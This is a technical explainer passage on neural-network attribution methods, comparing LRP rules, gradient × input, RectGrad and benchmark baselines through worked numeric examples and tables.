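LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative contributions separately, which prevents them from cancelling in the denominator. Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 gave sharp heatmaps for a wide range of networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that these values worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

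The sign convention for β varies. Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so α = 2 gives β = −1. They also mention α = β = 1/2. With that setting, inputs that lower the pre-activation get a positive share, because each one's negative contribution is divided by the sum of the negative contributions. Both inputs in the example above would then receive 1.5.

When β is above zero, conservation also requires each unit to have both positive and negative contributions. If all the contributions are positive, α = 2 gives the inputs twice the unit's relevance, because there are no negative contributions to subtract. This is probably rare in a large layer with many weights, but it happens easily in small examples.

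The z+ rule is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, so it propagates only positive contributions. It can be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, a theoretical framework for LRP. Since each input's share lies between 0 and 1, no pixel can receive more than the whole score. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves limits on the relevances for the whole αβ family. These limits don't depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike the corresponding limits for gradients and LRP-ε.

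LRP-γ equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches z+ as γ grows. In the single-unit example, γ = 9 already gives about 3.21 and −0.21.

### A two-layer network

The differences between the rules accumulate over several layers. Take a network without biases, with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Let

- unit A have pre-activation 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, so its activation is 1;
- unit B have pre-activation x₁ + x₂ = 3, so its activation is 3;
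- the score be S = 3A + B = 6.

Hidden units A and B each contribute 3 to the score. Both contributions are positive, so LRP-0 and the z+ rule give each unit the same relevance, 3. The two rules differ in the next step, because x₂ contributes −2 to unit A.

| | LRP-0 | z+ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ through A | 9 | 3 |
| x₁ through B | 1 | 1 |
| **x₁ in total** | **10** | **4** |
| x₂ through A | −6 | 0 |
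| x₂ through B | 2 | 2 |
| **x₂ in total** | **−4** | **2** |
| Sum of both inputs | 6 | 6 |

The relevances add up to the score of 6 under both rules, but x₂ counts as evidence against the class under LRP-0 and as evidence for it under the z+ rule.

Setting x₂ to zero raises A to 3 and lowers B to 1, so the score becomes 10. The presence of x₂ therefore lowered the score by 4, as LRP-0 indicates. The z+ rule counts x₂'s support for B but not its stronger suppression of A.

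Without x₁, however, the pre-activation of A is −2, so A outputs 0. B falls to 2 and the score becomes 2. Removing x₁ therefore lowers the score by 4, which equals its relevance under the z+ rule, whereas LRP-0 gives it 10. LRP-0 is wrong here because it treats A as a linear function that could contribute −6 to the score, although a ReLU's output can't fall below zero. The exact match with the z+ rule is a coincidence of these numbers, but the example shows that relevances can add up to the score and still be individually wrong.

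### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

We can find the LRP-0 result without calculating any relevances. While A and B are active, S = 3(3x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 10x₁ − 2x₂, so the gradients are 10 and −2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 10 and −4.

This works for any network of weighted sums and ReLUs. Let g_i be the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation of unit i. We can prove that R_i = a_i · g_i for every unit by working down through the layers.

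1. At the output, the relevance is S_c. The derivative of S_c with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there.
2. Suppose the claim holds for some layer, so that R_j = a_j · g_j for each unit j in it.
3. If unit j is active, its activation equals its pre-activation, so R_j / z_j = g_j. LRP-0 then passes (z_ij / z_j) · R_j = a_i · w_ij · g_j to unit i.
4. If unit j is inactive, a_j = 0. Its relevance is zero and it passes nothing on.
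5. Adding up what unit i receives gives R_i = a_i · Σ w_ij · g_j, where the sum runs over the active units j.
6. Backpropagation calculates g_i with the same sum, because it multiplies by the weights and blocks the gradient at inactive ReLUs. Therefore R_i = a_i · g_i, and the claim holds one layer further down.
7. At the pixels, this gives R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i, which is gradient × input.

Shrikumar and colleagues published a similar proof a year after LRP appeared. They followed the relevance through two layers and showed that the activation between them appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The small denominators that led to LRP-ε therefore do no harm when LRP-0 is used throughout a ReLU network, and we can skip the division and calculate gradient × input directly.

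The proof needs several conditions:

- **No stabiliser.** ε must be zero. For a small ε the two maps are very similar but not identical.
- **The bias in the denominator.** Step 3 requires z_j to be the full pre-activation. Shrikumar and colleagues say that conservation requires this too, but that is true only if we count the bias as a recipient of relevance.
- **Suitable nonlinearities.** Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at a pre-activation of 10 its gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives it nothing while LRP-0 still passes relevance through it. Each linear piece has to lie on a line through the origin, as both pieces of a ReLU do.
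- **Max-pooling that selects one unit.** The relevance must go entirely to the unit with the largest activation, as the gradient does.
- **The right starting value.** The output relevance must be the score itself. If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, the calculation has to start from the value before it.

The equivalence between LRP and gradient × input fails for networks that multiply activations together. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) makes this point about LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and criticises papers that call the two methods equivalent without qualification.

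Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to derivatives. They argued that the gradient at the image has no direct relationship to the value of the score and may point in a misleading direction. LRP doesn't need a differentiable network, as they said, but in ReLU networks their basic rule multiplies that same gradient by the input.

The other rules modify the gradient in a way that we can now state exactly. For an active unit, define c_i = R_i / a_i. Under LRP-0, c_i is the ordinary gradient. Under the z+ rule without biases, it is

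c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (z_j / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · c_j

where j runs over the active units in the layer above and k over all inputs of unit j. Compared with backpropagation, the z+ rule drops the negative weights and multiplies what remains by the ratio of the unit's pre-activation to its positive contributions. For unit A this ratio is 1/3, which is why x₁ receives 3 through A instead of 9. LRP-γ makes the same kind of change, but strengthens the positive weights without removing the negative ones.

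*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes LRP-γ as a gradient with a bias towards positive values and compares it with Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. LRP differs from those two methods because its rescaling keeps the total relevance constant.

If we use any of these rules in every layer down to the image, a pixel's relevance is x_i · c_i. RectGrad multiplies by the pixel values in a separate last step, which is easy to leave out. In LRP the multiplication is part of the contribution z_ij, so removing it requires a different rule for the first layer.

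### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. LRP-0 is a poor choice for this in deep networks because its equivalence with gradient × input means that its maps contain the gradient's noise, including any from shattered gradients. LRP-αβ gives cleaner maps, but they tend to look alike whichever class they are supposed to explain.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, show both problems on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They explained the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" with VGG-16, a deep image classifier. LRP-0 and LRP-αβ, each applied to the whole network, highlighted largely the same areas for both classes. The maps separated the two animals when Kohlbrenner and colleagues used different rules at different depths:

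- LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, where negative contributions help to distinguish one class from another;
- LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below, where the gradient is noisier;
- in some versions, a separate rule for the layer or layers nearest the pixels.

Another reason to avoid the z+ rule at the output is that a class score can be negative, unlike a hidden ReLU activation. If two units contribute 3 and −5 to a score of −2, LRP-0 gives them relevances of 3 and −5. The z+ rule assigns the whole −2 to the unit that contributed 3, so the only evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that such a sign inversion can affect every relevance in the layers below.

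They then measured how well the maps located objects. Their score is the density of positive relevance inside the box around an object, divided by the density in the whole image. A map that is the same everywhere scores 1, and higher is better. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and the shallower CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset whose images often contain several kinds of object.

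| Method | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules by depth (best version) | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1 throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The combination came first on both datasets, while the order of LRP-0 and LRP-αβ depended on the setting. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's weaker result on ImageNet to the depth of VGG-16, and LRP-αβ's weaker result on PASCAL VOC to its tendency to highlight every object in the picture. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because it changes both the network and the dataset.

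The measure assumes that the networks recognise the object and not its surroundings. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the background with average colours, and covering the object consistently lowered the score more. That supports the assumption on average, though not for each image. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it doesn't test whether the maps correctly identify evidence against a class.

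The size of the advantage depends on whether the score adjusts for the size of the box. Without that adjustment, the score is the fraction of positive relevance inside the box, and on ImageNet it is 0.714 for the combination and 0.710 for Guided Backpropagation. Most of the gain on ImageNet therefore comes from images with small objects.

There is less agreement on which rule to use in which layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and, near the input, a rule for pixels. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends LRP-γ for the lower layers, because they are closest to the finished map and noise is most visible there, and allows either LRP-γ or LRP-ε above them. Sarpong and Commey list LRP-γ as a rule for the upper layers. The argument from noisy gradients supports using LRP-γ in the lower and middle layers.

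*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also objects that users have to adjust the parameters or mix the rules for each dataset. This is a serious problem if they judge the result by eye, since they may choose the settings that produce the map they expected. Choosing the settings by a measured criterion reduces this freedom, but the map then depends on what the criterion rewards.

### Negative inputs and the z+ rule

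The z+ rule has two common formulas. One keeps the positive products, and the other keeps the positive weights:

(a_i · w_ij)⁺ / Σ (a_i · w_ij)⁺ or a_i · w_ij⁺ / Σ a_i · w_ij⁺

If no activation is negative, the two formulas are identical, because the product of an activation and a weight can then be positive only if the weight is positive. Samek and colleagues simplify the first formula to the second and state that they assume positive activations. This assumption holds after a ReLU, but not at a pixel layer with values from −0.5 to 0.5.

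Suppose a unit in the first layer has no bias and receives three such pixels:

| Pixel value | Weight | Contribution | Share if we keep positive products | Share if we keep positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (black) | −2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 (white) | 2 | 1 | 50% | 200% |
| −0.5 (black) | 1 | −0.5 | 0% | −100% |

The first black pixel raises the unit's activation as much as the white one does. If the rule keeps only positive products, these two pixels get equal shares. If it keeps only positive weights, the first black pixel gets nothing because its weight is negative, and the other black pixel gets a negative share, even though the rule was supposed to discard negative contributions. With a last weight of 2 instead of 1, the denominator in the positive-weight version would be zero.

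Other rules require the same care. *EVO-LRP* (2025) writes LRP-αβ with positive and negative weights separated, whereas Binder and colleagues separate the positive and negative products of inputs and weights. The usual form of LRP-γ also strengthens positive weights, so it strengthens a negative contribution when the input is negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a general version for inputs of either sign, which strengthens the products that have the same sign as the unit's pre-activation.

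Separating the products removes the problem with signs. But an input of zero still contributes a_i · w_ij = 0, whatever its weight, so all five rules give it no relevance. As with RectGrad, this is reasonable for hidden ReLU units.

Even there, Shrikumar and colleagues object that an inactive unit can carry information. In their example, a hidden unit has an activation of 2 when both inputs are at their reference value of zero, and the output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the unit switches off, which causes the output to fall to 0.1. LRP gives the inactive unit no relevance, so neither input receives any through it.

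## Why does a pixel with value zero get no score?

RectGrad and the common LRP rules multiply by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero, however large the gradient or the weight.

Smilkov and colleagues described the problem in 2017, two years before RectGrad appeared. They wrote that if black is stored as 0, multiplying the gradient by the image gives a map that never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They also found that the multiplication made maps look sharper, but it was unclear how much of the sharpness came from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in a photograph can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. They therefore showed their maps both with and without the multiplication.

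### The darkness detector at zero

When the darkness detector, f(x) = ReLU(1 − x), receives a black pixel at x = 0, the pixel's blackness is all the evidence there is, but none of these methods gives it any credit:

- In RectGrad, the unit's activation and the gradient that reaches it are both 1, so its importance score is 1. With any threshold of at least 0 but less than 1, the gradient passes, and the weight of −1 turns it into −1 at the pixel. The last step then gives 0 × (−1) = 0.
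- In LRP-0, the pixel contributes 0 × (−1) = 0 to the pre-activation, and the bias term contributes 1. The pixel therefore receives none of the relevance and the bias receives all of it.
- In LRP-αβ, the pixel's contribution is neither positive nor negative, so both parts of the formula give it zero. If an implementation leaves the bias out of the sums, it has to divide zero by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids this, but the pixel still gets zero.

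The problem isn't limited to a value of exactly zero:

| Pixel value | Score | Gradient | LRP-0 | RectGrad | Bias under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

As the pixel gets darker, the score rises, but the LRP-0 attribution shrinks towards zero. A dark grey pixel with brightness 0.2 counts as slight evidence against darkness, because it lowers the score by 0.2 compared with pure black. RectGrad's final cut removes these negative values, so its map is blank at every brightness.

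LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 is also unstable near zero. At x = 0.01, the pixel makes the only negative contribution, so it receives the entire negative share, −0.99. At x = 0 it receives nothing, so an imperceptible change in brightness moves the attribution across almost its whole range.

A heatmap of the pixels doesn't show the share that LRP-0 gives to the bias. In a larger network, the credit can also go to other pixels. Take a unit that detects a dark centre in a bright surround:

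f = ReLU(x_surround − x_centre)

For a white surround and a black centre, the unit outputs 1 − 0 = 1. It has no bias term. LRP-0 and gradient × input both assign 1 to the surround and 0 to the centre. The gradient is 1 for the surround and −1 for the centre, so the output is equally sensitive to both.

### Black squares, sunglasses and grey owls

Brocki and Chung demonstrated the effect on three networks. They call it input bias, meaning that an attribution depends on the numerical size of an input value, regardless of that value's role in the decision. Input bias is unrelated to a network's bias terms.

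For the first network, Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, and placed a black square on 2,000 of them at random. They then trained a classifier with three convolutional layers to detect the square, and it reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. Because the squares were placed at random, the rest of the photograph could not help the classifier. RectGrad gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero. When they left out the final multiplication, the map highlighted the square.

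The zeros follow from the arithmetic and could be predicted without an experiment. The second map is more informative because it shows that RectGrad's backward pass highlighted the square and the last step erased it. This is also the only one of the three cases where the relevant region is known in advance, and Brocki and Chung used histograms to compare the scores inside and outside it. But the region's boundary is less certain than they suggest. Photographs also contain natural black areas, so the network may recognise a square partly by its sharp edges, and then the pixels just outside it would matter too.

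The second network was a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. It has no class scores, so Brocki and Chung instead used the gradient of the similarity between each photograph's list and a list that represents the concept "eyeglasses". RectGrad left dark sunglasses blank and highlighted the area around them, while the version without the multiplication highlighted the glasses better.

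The dark-centre unit shows how this could happen. If the autoencoder detects sunglasses by their contrast with the skin, multiplying by the pixel values assigns the whole score to the skin. But unlike in the experiment with the squares, there is no independent record of which pixels the network used. The evidence is example maps and scatter plots of pixel values against scores, in which RectGrad's scores shrink as the pixel values approach zero.

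For the third demonstration, Brocki and Chung used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero is mid-grey on this scale, so they chose photographs of great grey owls. RectGrad suppressed the grey plumage, and their version represented the birds better. Centring the pixel values had only changed which pixels get no score, from black ones to mid-grey ones.

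A pixel's score shrinks gradually as its value approaches zero. With a gradient of 2, a white pixel at 0.5 gets a score of 1, while a light grey one at 0.1 gets 0.2. The scatter plots for the owls show the same narrowing around zero. As with the sunglasses, the evidence that the repaired map is better comes from looking at a few pictures. Brocki and Chung also picked a grey bird because it would show the effect, so the example shows that the effect can occur in a standard classifier, but not how often it spoils a map.

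All three demonstrations concern RectGrad. Brocki and Chung extend the claim to LRP in a single sentence, reasoning that it contains a similar multiplication, but they show no LRP maps. The derivation above supports this extension for any LRP rule that uses x_i · w_ij in the first layer, but not for rules that avoid this product at the pixels. Brocki and Chung also suggest that the multiplication explains why some maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised, but they don't test this.

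### Leaving out the multiplication

Their repair is to stop one step earlier. The attribution is then the gradient that reaches the pixel after RectGrad's thresholds:

attribution of x_i = g_i

For the black pixel in the darkness detector, this gives −1 instead of 0. The final step, which replaces negative values with zero, also has to be removed because it would turn the −1 back into 0. Brocki and Chung's formula leaves out both the multiplication and this step.

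Brocki and Chung justify the repair by saying that the red, green and blue values of an image don't intrinsically contain meaningful information about its class. This is too broad, because a pixel's value was what revealed the black square. Their argument is convincing if narrowed to say that brightness can be evidence for a class, but a larger pixel value is not stronger evidence merely because it is larger. They also consider the objection that multiplication makes maps less noisy when the object is bright, and reply that anyone who knows the object is bright should build that into the model.

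The repaired map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, rather than how much each pixel contributes to it. The detector's pixel gets −1 both at x = 0, where the score is 1, and at x = 0.9, where the score is 0.1. The map correctly shows that brightening the pixel would lower the score at the same rate in both cases, but it doesn't show that the black pixel produces a score ten times as high.

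Nor does the repair remove every dependence on the size of a value, because RectGrad still selects hidden units by activation × gradient. Suppose we add a second pixel and a second unit to the detector:

S = ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(3x₂), with x₂ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5

If x₁ = 0, the first unit has an activation of 1 and passes the gradient, so x₁ gets a score of −1. If x₁ = 0.8, the unit's activation is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so x₁ gets a score of 0. The true gradient is −1 in both cases. The score's dependence on hidden activations is easier to justify than its dependence on pixel values, because zero has a clear meaning for a hidden ReLU unit.

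Still, dropping the multiplication by the pixel value makes RectGrad less consistent. The multiplication applies to the input the same argument that Kim and colleagues made for activation × gradient. Without it, the method selects hidden units by contribution but scores pixels by sensitivity. Each value in the resulting map measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel through the selected units only, so it is usually neither the pixel's contribution nor its true gradient.

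Brocki and Chung (2023) acknowledge in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* that dropping the multiplication also loses information about sign. In the linear model f(x) = ωx, the gradient is ω whether x is positive or negative, so it can't show whether the input raises or lowers the output, as the product ωx does. The paper also repeats their warning about zero and low pixel values.

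Brocki and Chung published code for the repaired method, but their later comparisons don't include RectGrad, with or without the multiplication. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and two forms of SmoothGrad, and the 2023 paper tested the same four methods. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether the repair helps on ordinary photographs.

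### The case for a zero score

A score of zero is correct if the score is meant to measure the pixel's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The pixel already equals that baseline, so replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. Gradient × input is therefore exact for this pixel in any network, although it is only an estimate for other pixels.

Smilkov and colleagues accept this reasoning for linear systems. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to their assumptions. If they are right, an attribution map that leaves a black square blank is correct, but its author failed to state the baseline.

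The same reasoning casts doubt on the comparison in the black-square experiment. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) distinguish local explanations, such as the gradient, from global ones, such as gradient × input. They say the two should be compared separately because they capture different things. Brocki and Chung compared a map of contributions with a map of sensitivities and judged both by whether they highlighted the square.

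Few people looking at the map have a black baseline in mind, which weakens this defence. If we ask why a network detected sunglasses, we want to compare the face with the same face without sunglasses, where those pixels would show skin and eyes. In the black-square experiment, the natural baseline is the photograph before the square was added. With that baseline, the factor becomes 0 − x′_i, which is non-zero wherever the original photograph wasn't black. A contribution map can therefore highlight the square without becoming a sensitivity map.

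The defence also conflicts with LRP's aim of dividing the whole score, which is 1 for the detector's black pixel. The difference from a black baseline is f(0) − f(0) = 0, so there is nothing to divide. Zero is the correct total for that difference, but it doesn't explain the score of 1.

Changing the baseline only changes which pixel value gets zero. With a white baseline, a white pixel always gets zero, even in a network that detects brightness. Yeh and colleagues suggest random baselines, such as noise centred on zero or on the average input. Averaging the attributions over many baselines doesn't help if the network is linear over the relevant range, because the result equals the attribution for the average baseline. For example, if we average over all baseline brightnesses from 0 to 1, the dark-pixel detector gives a pixel of brightness x an attribution of 0.5 − x, which is 0.5 for black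 and zero for mid-grey.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a different argument for dropping the multiplication. It treats an explanation as a simple model that should approximate the network near a given input. If the network is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. The gradient does this exactly, whereas gradient × input gives each weight multiplied by its input. When an input is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, so the weight can't be recovered. For continuous data, the paper therefore recommends either the gradient or a modified gradient × input without the multiplication, which is the same as the gradient. This criterion suits someone who wants to predict what the model will do with other inputs, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to divide up one score.

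### Do benchmarks reward multiplying by the input?

Many benchmarks rank the pixels by attribution, replace some of them with a constant and measure how the output changes. If the constant is close to zero in the network's encoding, the benchmark uses nearly the same baseline as gradient × input. A small linear example shows the consequence. It has three pixels on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white:

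| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Fall in score if replaced by mid-grey (0) | Fall in score if replaced by black (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Which method does better in the benchmark depends on the colour that replaces the pixels, even though the network and both sets of attributions stay the same. With mid-grey, gradient × input ranks the pixels perfectly and the gradient puts the least important one first. With black, the gradient ranks them perfectly and gradient × input puts the most important one last.

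Yeh and colleagues put this in general terms. They define the infidelity of an explanation Φ as

E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and E is the average over such changes. The formula compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs. For tiny changes to one input at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. For changes that set one input to zero, the best explanation, multiplied by the input, gives the actual effect of removing that input. The choice of I therefore determines which explanation wins.

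Han and colleagues observed this with tables of numbers instead of images. They explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases, using data on life expectancy and home-equity loans, and then altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods when they set features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. The pattern held across both datasets and several models, and they concluded that the type of alteration directly determines how well a method performs.

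Image benchmarks often replace removed pixels with a constant near zero. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced Remove and Retrain (ROAR), uses the average value of each colour channel. That average is zero if the encoding is centred on the training data. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still replaces removed pixels with an average value.

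The 2023 experiments by Brocki and Chung help show whether this matters for images. They set pixels to zero, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and scored each method by the area between the two curves. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores 0. For Food101, a dataset of food photographs, they normalised the pixel values so that zero was the average colour. They tested an ordinary network and one trained on images with randomly zeroed pixels, which was meant to make the zeros less likely to disrupt its predictions.

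| Ranking of the pixels | Ordinary network | Network trained with zeroed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Gradient × input, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute values | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| SmoothGrad × input, absolute values | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |

Multiplying by the input made little difference when the ranking ignored the sign. The first two rows are identical, which could be a copying error, but the SmoothGrad rows also differ little. The large gains came from the signed products in the network trained with zeroed pixels. Brocki and Chung attribute these gains to the extra information in signed scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

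That is probably part of the reason, but the benchmark also suits these signs. A positive product means that, to a first approximation, setting the pixel to zero would lower the score, and the benchmark sets pixels to zero. If it had filled them in with black, the matching sign would have been that of the gradient times the pixel's distance from black. Brocki and Chung didn't try other constants, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from the sign itself and how much from the matching baseline. Even with a constant of zero, the signed gradient × input scored lower than the absolute gradient in the ordinary network.

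Retraining complicates the question further because, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out, the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method multiplies by the input, those positions partly trace the light and dark areas of the picture, so the network may recognise an object from the pattern of gaps. This would keep accuracy high, which counts against a method in ROAR but in its favour in Keep and Retrain (KAR). In tests by Kim and colleagues, gradient × input beat the plain gradient by more in KAR than in ROAR. This fits the explanation, but other causes could produce the same result.

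A separate ROAR test gives less support for the claim that multiplication ensures a good result. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also replaced the highest-ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 images with a constant. RectGrad performed about as well as Guided Backpropagation, and both did much worse than GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layers. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the distance from a baseline, also did poorly.

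Replacing pixels with a blurred copy of the image avoids choosing a constant. Brocki and Chung did this with ResNet-50 in 2022, using a blur strong enough to reduce accuracy to zero when it covered the whole image. SmoothGrad, without multiplication by the input, ranked first when they blurred up to 20% of the pixels. However, blurring hardly changes areas of uniform colour. The middle of a large black square would stay black, so a method that correctly highlighted it would score no higher for it.

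In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) likewise found that supposedly neutral replacement images affect both the maps and their evaluation. Repeating a benchmark with black, mid-grey and white replacements would show whether a method's lead depends on the fill colour.

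## Does the map change with brightness and colour encoding?

Two networks can score the same pictures identically but have different attribution maps because they receive brightness on different scales. A plain gradient map stays the same if every pixel value rises or falls by a constant, but a map that multiplies by the input changes. This difference helps to explain what happened when researchers changed the brightness of real photographs.

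### Adding a constant to the pixels

Let a unit in the first layer have the pre-activation z = w·x + b. Now add a constant m_i to each pixel i in every image. A second network can cancel this shift with a different bias term, b′ = b − w·m:

w·(x + m) + b′ = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = z

The first layer then has the same activations as before. If the two networks share all their other weights and biases, every later activation and every class score is the same too. The gradient g_i is also equal in both networks, because the shift changed no weights. But the products differ:

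(x_i + m_i) · g_i = x_i · g_i + m_i · g_i

Each pixel's gradient × input attribution changes by the shift times the gradient. LRP-0 equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so it changes by the same amount. The total relevance still equals the score because the first layer's bias terms gain whatever the pixels lose.

RectGrad's importance scores and thresholds are the same in both networks, and so are the relevances that LRP assigns to the hidden units. The maps depend on the scale only through the last step of the backward pass. If RectGrad omits its final multiplication, as Brocki and Chung proposed, a constant shift does not change its map.

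The shift has a more complicated effect on LRP-αβ because it can turn a negative pixel value positive, which moves the pixel's contribution from the negative part of the formula to the positive part or the other way round.

If we change the units by dividing all pixel values by 255 and multiplying the first layer's weights by 255, the gradient becomes 255 times as large, but gradient × input stays the same. If preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different number, the gradients of the three channels grow by different factors, which changes the balance of colours in the gradient map.

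### Swapping light and dark

Inversion replaces x with 1 − x, so that black becomes 1 and white becomes 0. To keep the same scores, the first layer needs the weights −w and the bias b + Σ w_i:

−w·(1 − x) + b + Σ w_i = w·x + b

The gradient changes sign, and the product becomes

(1 − x_i) · (−g_i) = x_i · g_i − g_i

This is the same result as for a shift of −1, because white is zero in both encodings. If the map shows absolute values, the plain gradient looks the same before and after the inversion. But the size of gradient × input changes from x_i · |g_i| to (1 − x_i) · |g_i|. A light pixel at 0.9 loses eight-ninths of its attribution, and a dark pixel at 0.1 gets nine times as much.

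The one-pixel darkness detector shows both changes. In every row of the table, the network scores a black pixel 1 and a mid-grey pixel 0.5.

| Input encoding | Network | Black: value × gradient | Bias, for black | Mid-grey: value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | ReLU(1 − x) | 0 × (−1) = 0 | 1 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | ReLU(0.5 − x) | −0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 × (−1) = 0 |
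| 0 to 1, inverted | ReLU(x) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Depending on the encoding, the same black pixel gets an attribution of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the mid-grey pixel counts as evidence against darkness, as irrelevant or as evidence for darkness. With a threshold of at least 0 but less than 0.5, RectGrad gives the same values, except that its final cut replaces the mid-grey pixel's −0.5 with 0.

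Each attribution is correct relative to the colour stored as zero, but a reader who doesn't know the encoding can't tell which colour that is.

### Handwritten digits on two scales

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* proposes a requirement called input invariance. If a transformation of the input leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it should leave the explanation unchanged as well.

To test this, the paper uses a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network is a copy with adjusted first-layer biases, and it receives the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks compute the same scores, so both have an accuracy of 98.3%.

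The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for the two networks. PatternNet looks for the input pattern that excites a unit. Gradient × input gave different maps. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so on the scale from −1 to 0 a fully white stroke has the value zero. Multiplying by zero leaves the middle of the stroke blank, so gradient × input can give attributions only to the background and the grey edges.

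For methods that compare the input with a reference, the result depended on the reference:

| Method | Same map after a uniform shift? | Same map after adding a checkerboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of black | yes | no |
| LRP | no | no |
| PatternAttribution | yes | yes |

The paper defines the black baseline as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, so a uniform shift moves the image and the baseline together. The difference between them, by which Integrated Gradients multiplies, stays the same. A baseline of zero stays fixed under the shift, so it is a black picture for the original network and a white picture for the copy. The two maps therefore compare the same digit with different baseline pictures.

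The checkerboard adds different constants to different pixels. The original network's black image now corresponds to black plus a checkerboard, but a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset is still uniform. Integrated Gradients therefore fails with this baseline too, and the checkerboard appears in the map. PatternAttribution passes because it derives its reference from the covariance between the inputs and a unit's output, and adding the same checkerboard to every image doesn't change that covariance.

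The paper then goes further and chooses the shift so that the map shows a particular picture, a hand-drawn cat. If ŝ_i is the desired attribution for a given digit, solving (x_i + m_i) · g_i = ŝ_i gives

m_i = ŝ_i / g_i − x_i

The paper limits the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stays visible. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cat appeared in the maps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

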